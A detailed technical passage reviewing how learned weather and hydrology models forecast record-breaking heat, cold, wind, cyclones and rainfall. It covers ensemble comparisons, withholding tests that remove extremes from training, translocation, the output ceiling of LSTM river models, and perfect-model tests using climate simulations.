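| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 95.8% | 76.5% | 0.18 |
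| Wind | GraphCast | 91.3% | 68.1% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90.2% | 36.0% | 0.15 |

For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 1,521, of which 531 were correct and 990 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 380, of which 268 were correct and 112 were false alarms. HRES therefore correctly forecast 263 more records but produced 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 extra false alarms per extra correct forecast. For cold and wind records, the ratio was about two. If a missed heat record costs a city more than 3.3 times as much as a false alarm, the city is better off with the raw HRES forecast, and otherwise with Aurora's. Messori and colleagues cite a similar finding for temperature and wind extremes in general. HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the loss it prevents, and ECMWF's learned model AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive.

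The ranking changed with the score because the models differed in how often they forecast records. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues averaged squared errors over observed records only, as Zhang had done. It did worst in longer forecasts under the threshold-weighted squared error, which penalises false alarms more than misses. False alarms made up 65–86% of HRES's total on that score, while most of Aurora's and Pangu-Weather's totals came from misses. Under the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, HRES did best in short forecasts, but Aurora did better on heat at ten days, and both Aurora and GraphCast did better on cold in medium and long forecasts.

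They also split the threshold-weighted squared error into discrimination and miscalibration. Discrimination was similar for all the models, though always lowest for Pangu-Weather, so most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration. For HRES, miscalibration rose steeply with forecast length, partly because even an ideal single simulation of the weather counts as miscalibrated on this measure.

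The October results are less favourable to learned models than the June ones, in which GraphCast beat HRES even in one-day forecasts. The two studies differ in year, grid, reference and model versions, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the change. HRES-fc0 may have helped HRES in October. In both studies, however, the large advantage Zhang found for HRES disappeared once the score counted false alarms.

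### Ensemble forecasts of record heat

Comparing ensembles avoids the question of whether a single forecast should predict extremes or stay closer to the average. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the IFS ensemble, using forecasts of temperature over land in 2022 made 12 to 120 hours ahead. They also included a statistically corrected version of the IFS ensemble, because forecasting centres rarely issue raw output. The correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread separately for each grid cell and forecast length.

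The table shows their results for heat records against HRES-fc0. The first two columns of numbers are for 72-hour forecasts. An occurrence ratio above 1 means records happened more often than forecast. The last column gives the range over all forecast lengths.

| Forecast | Brier skill over the raw IFS ensemble | Occurrence ratio | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble, raw | 0% | 1.48 | 39–45% |
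| IFS ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Overall, the learned ensembles assigned about the right probability to records, and their forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed the threshold were also well calibrated. The raw IFS ensemble was too narrow, especially on the warm side. In London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature broke the local record, every IFS member was too cool in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while WeatherGen assigned substantial probability to temperatures close to the observed one. In Brussels on the same day, the learned ensembles at first forecast temperatures that were too high, but later forecasts corrected this.

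The corrected IFS ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ensembles, so a simple correction can prevent many of the raw ensemble's misses. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the raw ensemble's and about 12% better than the corrected ensemble's. The 12% figure is more relevant to a forecasting centre that already corrects its output.

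WeatherNext 2's advantage over the raw ensemble also varied by region. It was 31–32% for heat extremes in Asia, but 9–12% for records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where WeatherGen's advantage was 1–2%. ECMWF has increased the resolution of the IFS ensemble since 2022, so the gap could be different now. Results were mixed when the forecasts were scored against ERA5, although station readings supported the learned ensembles. Wessel and colleagues conclude that even if learned models have trouble extrapolating, this did not make the learned ensembles' forecasts of record heat worse than those of the IFS ensemble.

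### Skill further beyond the record

A temperature just above the old record is a weak test of extrapolation, so Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the threshold further beyond the record in steps of local record depth. They compared four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, using a 1.5-degree grid and forecasts two to ten days ahead. The results here use the threshold-weighted CRPS, with ERA5 as the reference.

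In two-day forecasts of heat, the learned ensembles were 18–34% better than the IFS ensemble at the record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. In ten-day forecasts, their advantage grew from 2–10% to 26–46% over the same range. If the learned models could not forecast temperatures above the historical record, one would expect their advantage to shrink as the threshold rose.

Part of the increase, though, comes from the IFS ensemble getting worse. In two-day forecasts, it predicted heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record 8.3 times as often as ERA5 showed it. Wessel and colleagues had found that it forecast heat too rarely at the record itself. The results may differ because Van Velthoven and colleagues took their thresholds from ERA5, and the IFS can cross these without unusual weather where it is persistently warmer than ERA5. Among the learned ensembles,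 U-Cast and GenCast-mini forecast heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record more than twice as often as it occurred, while WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen forecast it about two-thirds as often.

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records in two-day forecasts came from cases in which no record occurred. It assigned lower probability to records that did not happen, while its tail score on those that did happen hardly changed. On actual records, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the IFS ensemble's, and 18% worse on the 28 cases that lay two standard deviations beyond the record. Scoring only actual records favours an ensemble that forecasts them too often, so these results do not prove that WeatherNext 2 was worse. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but the improvement is poor evidence that WeatherNext 2 gives better warning of heatwaves that do break records.

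The evidence was stronger for the other three learned ensembles. At the record threshold, they improved on cases both with and without a record, and 54–58% of their gain came from cases without one. The evidence was also stronger for extreme cold. When cold more than two standard deviations beyond the record occurred, all four learned ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's average tail score was about half the IFS ensemble's. Most of those cases probably came from a few cold spells, though.

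Results for wind were mixed. In two-day forecasts at the record threshold, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds 5.3 times as often as they occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the ensemble at every forecast length, both at the record and at every margin beyond it, but it was almost 20% worse on ordinary winds in two-day forecasts.

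### The case for physics-based models

In November 2026, Messori and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons and concluded that physics-based models still outperform AI models on record-breaking events and on the peak intensity of very severe events. They searched Web of Science on 30 October, screened 646 papers and kept 73. They excluded preprints, which left out the four studies that followed Zhang's. Only a few of the 73 papers dealt with records, and Zhang's was the only systematic global test among them. Their conclusion about records therefore applies mostly to deterministic models.

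In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were about as accurate as HRES at individual places. HRES had smaller errors over the whole region and period combined, but it was worse at forecasting the sharp cooling afterwards. In the heatwave of June 2023 in northern China, a learned ensemble called GenEPS gave better probability forecasts than ECMWF's ensemble, but the average forecast of each ensemble was still too cool in the northeast.

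In other cases, learned models predicted the timing or location of an event better than physics-based models but misjudged its strength. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted its arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but they did not reproduce the sudden drop. The researchers who studied the front suggest that the learned models had picked up the usual speed of such fronts. If so, they got the timing right because the front moved at a typical speed, and the same reliance on typical behavior could explain why they missed its unusual sharpness. In the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES and described its development better in forecasts made a few days ahead. But it underestimated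 the total, even in forecasts that began as the rain was starting.

The October studies weaken the general claim that learned models fail beyond the historical record, at least for temperature, but they do not overturn everything in Zhang's paper. The deterministic learned models still miss most records when someone reads their output directly, and HRES still had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. The ensemble results come from a single year, and neither study included rainfall. Most earlier published ensemble tests came from the models' own developers, so these two studies of other groups' models are useful.

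### Windstorms

The wind results above provide little information about the gusts that bring down trees and power lines. Van Velthoven and colleagues averaged winds over cells more than 100 km wide and sampled them twice a day, so a storm's strongest winds could be averaged out or occur between samples.

The case studies in the review by Messori and colleagues suggest that learned models forecast the path and structure of storms better than their peak winds. For high-impact winter storms on the US East Coast, learned models had errors up to 20–30% smaller than those of physics-based models. For the European windstorm Poly, a regional physics-based model did better than the learned model Bris, which missed the strongest winds near the centre and forecast winds and pressures that were physically inconsistent with each other. Bris, which has a fine grid over the Nordic region, had forecast strong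 winds over Norway better than the IFS, but the regional model was again better for the very strongest winds.

Tropical cyclones follow a similar pattern. Learned models generally forecast their tracks better than physics-based models do, but their intensity worse. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models matched the US global model on the track but made the storm too weak. Most of this evidence comes from deterministic models. Much of the underestimated intensity could come from training on average error, which mutes extremes, or from ERA5, where cyclones are too weak.

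### Extreme rainfall

Rainfall is harder to test because the reference data are less reliable, so Zhang and colleagues left it out. Biegert and colleagues included it in June and found that GraphCast had a clear advantage, but they used ERA5 rainfall, which comes largely from the older IFS version used to produce the reanalysis.

In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) studied August 2022, when Pakistan had severe floods and China had a record heatwave. They turned three deterministic models (GraphCast, FuXi and Nvidia's SFNO) into 50-member ensembles by slightly altering the starting conditions, then compared them with the IFS ensemble and AIFS ENS. They scored forecasts of days above the local 99th percentile using a rescaled AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

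The choice of model mattered much more than how Almeida and colleagues altered the starting conditions. One day ahead, the best GraphCast ensemble scored 0.94 for the heat in China and 0.86 for the rain in Pakistan. With one type of alteration, GraphCast's score for rain stayed above 0.6 for seven days. FuXi's fell from 0.83 to 0.32 as the forecasts got longer, and SFNO's never reached 0.44. SFNO does not forecast rain directly. A separate network, trained on ERA5, estimates rain from SFNO's forecasts, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that this network performs poorly when those forecasts contain errors.

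AIFS ENS, which ECMWF trained as an ensemble from the start, beat the IFS ensemble for about five days on the rain and six days on the heat. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two events in one month. Almeida and colleagues started the learned models from ERA5 and also used ERA5 as the reference, which probably helped those models. The evidence would be weaker if their version of AIFS ENS had August 2022 in its training data, as the current version does. The score measures only how well the forecast probabilities separate extreme days from others, so it does not show whether the forecast rainfall totals were right.

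Regional studies in the review had mixed results. GraphCast had the smallest average errors for rainfall over Bangladesh, but it gave more false alarms for extreme rain than two physics-based models. Over China, AIFS generally had smaller errors than the IFS, but which model was better for extreme rain depended on the score. A version of FuXi downscaled to 1 km beat HRES there, though both underestimated the heaviest rain. Finer grids seem to help learned models, but few of these studies compared ensembles or examined record-breaking rainfall.

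### Atmospheric rivers

Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring floods when they reach mountains. According to the review, learned models place these bands well and forecast the amount of moisture moving over each grid cell as well as or better than physics-based models. But the atmospheric rivers they forecast tend to be too small, too weak and too smooth. Along the US West Coast, HRES was better than five learned models at detecting atmospheric rivers during the first four days. Aurora had small errors in the individual weather variables, yet it was the worst of the five at detection.

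Detection methods identify an atmospheric river only if the moisture flow passes a threshold over a long enough area, so a forecast that slightly underestimates the flow can cause them to miss the whole river. Messori and colleagues add that researchers designed many detection methods for physics-based models and reanalyses, which may put learned models at a disadvantage. These studies concern atmospheric rivers in general, so they offer little direct evidence about record-breaking ones.

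### Combining the two kinds of model

AI and physics-based models have different strengths, so combining them often works better than using either alone. Hybrids gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements over physics-based models alone of any approach in the review. In one hybrid, Chinese researchers nudged a physics-based global model towards FuXi's large-scale weather patterns. The hybrid kept the physics-based model's skill at forecasting rainfall and cyclone intensity and gained FuXi's skill at forecasting cyclone tracks.

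Researchers forecast the July 2023 floods in northern China by running a regional physics-based model twice, taking the weather at its edges first from the US global model and then from the AI model Pangu-Weather. Forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain were useful up to three days ahead with the US model and up to 8.5 days ahead with Pangu-Weather. This is a single event, but the regional model could produce the extreme rain itself once it had a good forecast of the surrounding weather.

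## Testing extrapolation by removing extremes from training

A model that correctly forecasts a record-breaking event may have extrapolated from weaker events, or it may have learned from equally strong events in other parts of the world. Comparisons on records cannot separate the two, because testers take the training data as they find them. In a withholding test, the tester deliberately removes a class of extreme events from the training data and checks whether the model can still predict them. The procedure has five steps:

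1. Choose a measure of strength and a cutoff, such as a cyclone's central pressure or a flood's return period.
2. Remove every training sample beyond the cutoff, along with any neighbouring samples that would give the event away.
3. Train a new model on the rest, starting from random values so that it keeps no trace of the removed events.
4. Train a control model on a dataset of the same size that keeps the extremes and loses ordinary samples instead.
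5. Test both models on the removed kind of event and on ordinary weather.

If the control succeeds where the model trained without extremes fails, the smaller amount of training data cannot explain the failure. The scores on ordinary weather show whether a standard evaluation would have detected it.

### Removing the strongest tropical cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the original, deterministic version of FourCastNet. They use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but stronger and rarer than anything in the training data.

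They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, which falls as the storm intensifies. They removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly the pressure of a Category 3 cyclone in ERA5. One stage of FourCastNet's training compares its forecasts with the next two time steps, so they also removed the two samples before each of these. Together, these removals took out a quarter of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

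| Training set | What was removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with strong cyclones | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | All samples below 988 hPa in the tropics | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Better than with no strong cyclones, worse than Full |
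| None in the North Atlantic | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Better than with no strong cyclones, worse than Full |

Sun and colleagues trained 25 models, five on each of the five training sets, from different random starting values. They tested them on the 20 cyclones of 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and treated these as Category 5. More cyclones actually reached Category 5 in those years, but ERA5 underestimates the strength of many. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each training set produced 5,100 forecasts from a given stage of the storms, though the number of independent cases is still close to 20.

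The models trained without strong cyclones did reasonably well for about a day when started from a weak storm. Once the real storm approached 988 hPa, the forecast storm intensified much more slowly, and its pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When started from a storm already past the cutoff, the models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

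Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the Full and Random models reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. Sun and colleagues call these false negatives the worst type of error for critical decisions, because the models forecast a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

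The same models were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, tropical weather, Category 1–2 cyclones and the tracks of Category 5 cyclones. A developer who checked only the usual scores would have had no reason to reject them.

Testing only on storms that became Category 5 makes any forecast look too weak, because of the forecaster's dilemma. But the control models were tested on the same 20 storms, so this selection cannot explain why they did so much better.

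The removal rule may explain part of the failure. Suppose ten storms reach 990 hPa, and five of them deepen past 988 hPa within 12 hours while the other five stall. The rule deletes the samples that show the first five deepening, so the network learns that storms at 990 hPa always stall. In a natural record, storms become gradually rarer as intensity increases, with no sharp cutoff. The random control cannot rule out this effect because it keeps both storms that deepen and storms that stall.

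### Removing strong cyclones from one ocean

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often reach such values. Learning from these low values did not help the network with tropical cyclones, which work differently from winter storms. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour and has its strongest winds near the centre, while a mid-latitude storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. Winds strengthen markedly as pressure drops in the tropics, but low pressure outside the tropics often comes with light winds.

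Strong cyclones from another ocean basin were more useful. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the removed cyclone samples and the North Atlantic for about 9%. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one of these basins, the models still forecast that all the tested Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, and many forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the fully trained ones. Sun and colleagues suggest these models did worse on the rest because they had fewer intense storms to learn from.

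They found the partial success surprising because the network could have used location information implicit in the inputs to learn separate rules for each ocean. They later called this kind of learning "translocation."

### Checking the balance between wind and pressure

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms were physically consistent. A few kilometres above the surface, the winds circling a tropical cyclone are close to gradient-wind balance:

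$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a constant-pressure surface, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V$ is the speed of the circling wind, $g$ is gravity and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push on the moving air.

For example, 100 km from the centre of a storm at 20° latitude, a wind of 40 m/s needs a pressure surface that rises by about 1.8 m for every kilometre outward. If the forecast surface rises by only half as much, it can balance a wind of 28 m/s, so a forecast of 40 m/s would be inconsistent with its own pressure field.

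Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied the balance at all distances from the centre. Forecasts from both the Full models and the models trained without strong cyclones violated it within about 200 km of the centre. In forecasts that started from strong storms, the pressure pattern implied a wider ring of strongest winds than the forecast winds showed.

Checking the forecasts for this balance would not have warned of the failure here, because the models that forecast the storms well were no more consistent with it than the ones that failed. The check can be done without observations. The similarity between the models also suggests that the lack of balance was not the main cause of the failure. Sun and colleagues doubt that forcing a network to satisfy the balance would be enough to make it forecast unseen storms.

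### How models forecast Dubai's 2024 rainfall

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, give a 24-hour total of 259.5 mm at the wettest station, reportedly a national record, and 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's rain. In ERA5, the average over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm.

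*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast peak rainfall of more than 50 mm five days ahead. They underestimated the storm's total rainfall by only about 10% and 15% respectively. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm even eight days ahead. FuXi got the time and place right, but its five-day forecast peaked at around 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so the learned models did not outperform it here.

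GraphCast and AIFS had forecast about one and a half times the local maximum, which looks like extrapolation. To check for translocation, Sun and colleagues searched ERA5 for storms of the same type between 20°N and 50°N, excluding tropical cyclones. They found many with at least as much rain as the Dubai storm, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The humidity and the southerly wind at Dubai had each been within their local ranges. Together they carried a locally unprecedented amount of moisture northwards, but that combination was not unusual in the wider region.

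Sun and colleagues then calculated which parts of the input affected the models' forecast of rain in Dubai six hours later. GraphCast relied mostly on nearby conditions but was also weakly sensitive to conditions across the globe. AIFS was sensitive to a long band of latitudes. They take this as support for translocation, while noting that a wide field of view does not prove that a model learned from distant storms. A wide field of view may not be necessary, because GraphCast applies the same learned rules at every location. Training on a storm in Florida can therefore change how it forecasts rain in Dubai, even if current conditions in Florida don't affect that forecast.

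The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training data. Training GraphCast from scratch would have cost too much, so researchers trained the finished model a little further on data for 2008–2017, with rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area capped at 30 mm in 12 hours. The forecast peak for Dubai then fell to just above 30 mm. Forecasts of heavy rain in the tropics, which has different causes, hardly changed.

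This shows that the rainfall recorded for distant storms in the training data affects the forecast for Dubai. It is less clear whether the original forecast depended on those storms. A true withholding test would delete them, but here they stayed in the training data with false rainfall totals. The extra training therefore taught GraphCast that storms of this type never bring more than 30 mm, and even a model that could extrapolate might have learned the same false limit.

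Sun and colleagues found no evidence of extrapolation. For the five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023, which brought about 90–100 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm. The training data contained even wetter storms, so the model underestimated amounts within the range it was trained on. But these storms were chosen because they turned out to be extreme, and a model trained on squared error should underestimate such cases five days ahead. This effect can be large. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai peaked at 44 mm, well above the local maximum, so most of its shortfall at five days came from smoothing rather than the rarity of the event. Sun and colleagues accept that smoothing could also have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

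### What "unprecedented" should mean

Messori and colleagues conclude that an event can be unprecedented at one location yet have precedents in a global model's training data. Anyone claiming that a model predicted an unprecedented event therefore needs to specify where, and in which variables, the event was unprecedented.

In the cyclone experiment, the training data also had to include strong storms that worked in the same way as those being forecast. Pressures below 988 hPa were common in the data outside the tropics, but they did not help. A single variable can also mislead in the other direction, as in Dubai, where the wind and humidity were each within the local range.

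Translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from similar conditions in other regions, may explain some of the learned models' success on local heat records. A record temperature in London could be ordinary for a July day in Madrid, although the weather patterns behind the two may differ. For the hottest parts of the Persian Gulf, models have no hotter region to learn from, so good forecasts of London records are weak evidence that they can forecast records in the Gulf. The same problem would arise for the world's strongest cyclones.

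### A storm generator trained without Hurricane Harvey

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result for a different kind of model, StormGen, which generates hourly rainfall maps of whole storms over southeast Texas. StormGen learned from 2015–2024 rainfall in HRRR, a US weather model that takes in radar and other observations. In normal use, it starts from six hours of rain and a description of the desired storm, including its duration and rainfall intensity.

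For the withholding test, Tsao and colleagues set a boundary for extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall and removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from the training data. These included Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the opening rainfall of each removed storm and a general setting for extreme storms derived from the remaining data, but not the storm's own duration or peak.

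StormGen generated 32 versions of each storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak. This share varied between storms but was not systematically lower for more severe ones.

For Harvey, StormGen generated 64 versions of the storm from a single hour of rain near the time of landfall. The versions lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available HRRR record, and like Harvey they brought rain in repeated bursts. The rainfall totals were less accurate. The median version brought 268 mm in the first 24 hours over two watersheds north of central Houston, compared with 168 mm in HRRR, and one version in ten exceeded about 460 mm.

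Tsao and colleagues suggest that StormGen has learned relationships that allow some extrapolation. This does not contradict the cyclone experiment, because FourCastNet had to predict whether a storm would intensify, whereas StormGen was set to produce an extreme one. The test shows that StormGen can generate storms beyond the boundary when set to do so, but not that it could predict them. Applying the same setting to the first hour of an ordinary storm would help to show how much the opening rain contributed to the result.

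The boundary also applied to combinations of duration and intensity, so the remaining data could include some storms that lasted as long as a removed one and others that rained as hard. In that case, StormGen only had to combine the two. Tsao and colleagues add that the generated storms tend to be too long and too wet, so they need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return levels. They recommend using the storms as scenarios for stress tests, not as extra years of data.

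### Removing large floods from river models

Hydrologists had used withholding tests before these studies. The usual learned model of river flow is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes daily weather in sequence and carries information from one day to the next. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained one LSTM on 498 US catchments together. For each catchment, they trained it only on years in which the highest flow had a return period of five years or less, then tested it on years with larger floods.

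They compared it with an LSTM that had to conserve water, a simpler hydrological model called SAC-SMA and the physics-based US National Water Model. These are the median results for the years with large floods:

| Model | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | Error in the highest 2% of flows |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% |
| SAC-SMA | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% |

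The LSTM also had the smallest average error in peak flow for every size of flood except those with return periods of 25–100 years, for which the National Water Model was slightly better. That model had an advantage because its developers had calibrated it on a period that included large floods. Frame and colleagues concluded that the common worry that learned models are unreliable in extreme floods was wrong. They were surprised that forcing the LSTM to conserve water made it worse, since an ordinary LSTM can lose excess rain.

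This result looks much better than FourCastNet's, but the test was easier. Frame and colleagues defined large floods separately for each catchment. A flow that counts as a 100-year flood in a dry catchment may occur every year in a wet one, so the training data probably still contained many flows of that size. The LSTM could have learned from them by translocation.

### Why an LSTM's output has a ceiling

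LSTMs also have a limit that no withholding test is needed to find, because it follows from their equations:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t), \qquad \hat y_t = b + \sum_k w_k\, h_{t,k}$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory on day $t$, a list of numbers called cell states, and $\odot$ multiplies lists item by item. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new information $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory to use. All the gates lie between 0 and 1. The last equation turns the result into a predicted flow, using weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$ that are fixed after training.

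The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every $h_{t,k}$ does too. The predicted flow therefore can never exceed

$$b + \sum_k |w_k|$$

however much rain falls. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments. They also looked for the highest flow the models would produce in practice by feeding them extreme rainfall. Flows are in millimetres per day, averaged over the catchment.

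| Cell states | Training data | Ceiling | Highest flow produced | Highest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The smallest model could not reproduce the flows on 66 days in its own training data because they exceeded the highest flow it could predict. When Baste and colleagues gave it 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, its output stayed at or below 60 mm. Larger networks and more varied data raised both limits, but both remained well below the highest observed flows.

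The ceiling is only part of the explanation, because many of the cell states were still far from their limits during one-day storms. Baste and colleagues found that the input gate blocked most of the extra rain before it reached the memory, or the forget gate discarded much of what the memory already held. In the three cases with the most runoff, increasing the one-day rainfall by 39%, from a 50-year to a 300-year amount, raised the LSTM's flow by only 6%. In a real catchment, the share of rain that runs off usually grows in larger storms, because more of the ground is saturated.

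Baste and colleagues compared the LSTM with a hybrid in which a network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model. The hybrid has no fixed ceiling, and its predicted flow rose by 51% in the same cases. Yet the LSTM did better on ordinary tests, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84, against 0.79 for the hybrid. It also had smaller errors on the 201 days of real heavy rain on which the experiment was based, so its scores on observed heavy rain had not revealed the problem.

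In their experiment, they changed the rainfall but left temperature, sunshine and snow as they were, so some inputs may have combined conditions that never occur together. This can't explain the ceiling, which holds for any input, but it could have affected how the gates behaved.

Tests that withhold extremes from training show a smaller difference between LSTMs and hybrid models. Acuña Espinoza and Loritz (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found that the two performed similarly in most cases, but in the most extreme cases the hybrids had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks. This fits the idea of a ceiling on LSTM predictions, which would matter only when a flood comes close to it. Baste and colleagues think better training could reduce the problem, but giving more weight to high flows improved predicted peaks and reduced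 overall accuracy.

### What withholding tests cannot settle

Sun and colleagues used only one architecture in the cyclone experiment, which they chose because it was available and needed relatively little computing power to train. Each model still took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors, so the 25 models used roughly 700 processor-days. The researchers expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but this remains untested. They did not test a learned ensemble in either of their studies.

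Training a finished model further, as in the Dubai experiment, takes much less computation than training a new one from scratch. But the model has already learned from the events the tester wants to remove, and a short period of extra training may not erase what it learned.

In these tests, a failure is easier to interpret than a success. If a model fails where its control succeeds, it needed the removed events, at least for that cutoff. If it succeeds, the tester still has to show that no similar events remained in the training data. This is hard when each sample describes the whole atmosphere, because two storms can be alike in some variables and different in others.

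The cutoff matters too. Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet could extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5, and it might have managed a smaller step. They also note that models might be able to learn some kinds of extreme from weaker examples, and suggest testing heatwaves, cold spells and atmospheric rivers in the same way.

Baste and colleagues object that the tests are unrealistic because nobody building a flood model would discard the largest floods on record. This is a fair criticism of the tests as a measure of everyday performance. But the next record flood will also be missing from the training data, and giving more weight to past extremes cannot supply an example of it. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest adding stronger storms from physics-based simulations to the training data.

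## Testing against simulated extremes and warmer climates

Physics-based simulations can supply extremes for testing as well as for training. A climate model can produce thousands of years of weather under fixed conditions, so a tester can count 1,000-year heatwaves directly instead of estimating their frequency from 45 years of data. The tester can also warm the simulated climate beyond anything on record. But the results describe the simulator's climate, which differs from the real one.

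### The perfect-model test

In a perfect-model test, a long physics-based simulation is treated as reality, so its data are correct by definition. The tester trains the learned model on a short part of the simulation, then compares the model's return levels with those counted in the full run. Patel and Schneider used the same design to test statistical fits.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, using PlaSim, a simplified global climate model with grid cells about 300 km wide. They trained an emulator, whose architecture is based on Pangu-Weather, on 100 years of PlaSim weather. As a reference, they ran PlaSim 50,000 times through the same summer, starting each run on 2 July from almost the same state. They recorded the average temperature over France and over the US Midwest in the week from 1 August. Then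 they ran the emulator 50,000 times from the same starting conditions.

The emulator produced weeks much hotter than any in its training data, where the maximum for France was 33.0 °C. But its average temperature and variability were both wrong, so its return periods were wrong even on a scale of decades. It gave the right temperature for a 2,000-year event in France only because its curve happened to cross PlaSim's at that point. A tester who checked only that return period would have approved the emulator. A model's ability to generate unseen extremes is therefore weak evidence that it generates them at the right rate.

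The return periods in this experiment cover only summers that begin from that particular state on 2 July, so a 1,000-year heatwave occurs in one in 1,000 of those summers. For France, Lancelin and colleagues chose the state that had led to the hottest target week in the training century, so the same heat is probably rarer across all of PlaSim's summers.

### How rare-event sampling works

Counting rare events directly takes a great deal of computing. If an event has probability $p$ and the tester runs $N$ independent summers, the typical relative error of the estimated probability is

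$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

For a 1,000-year event, the error is 158% with 400 summers and still 32% with 10,000. Few groups could run a detailed climate model for that many summers.

Rare-event sampling reduces the cost by concentrating the computing on runs that are heading towards the event. The version that Lancelin and colleagues used, called diffusion Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Start several hundred runs of the physics-based model from slightly different states.
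2. Stop at set dates and give each run a score for how likely it is to end in extreme heat.
3. Drop some low-scoring runs and replace them with copies of high-scoring ones, keeping the total constant.
4. Alter each copy very slightly so that it develops differently from the original, then continue.
5. At the end, count the extremes, giving less weight to runs that the selection favoured.

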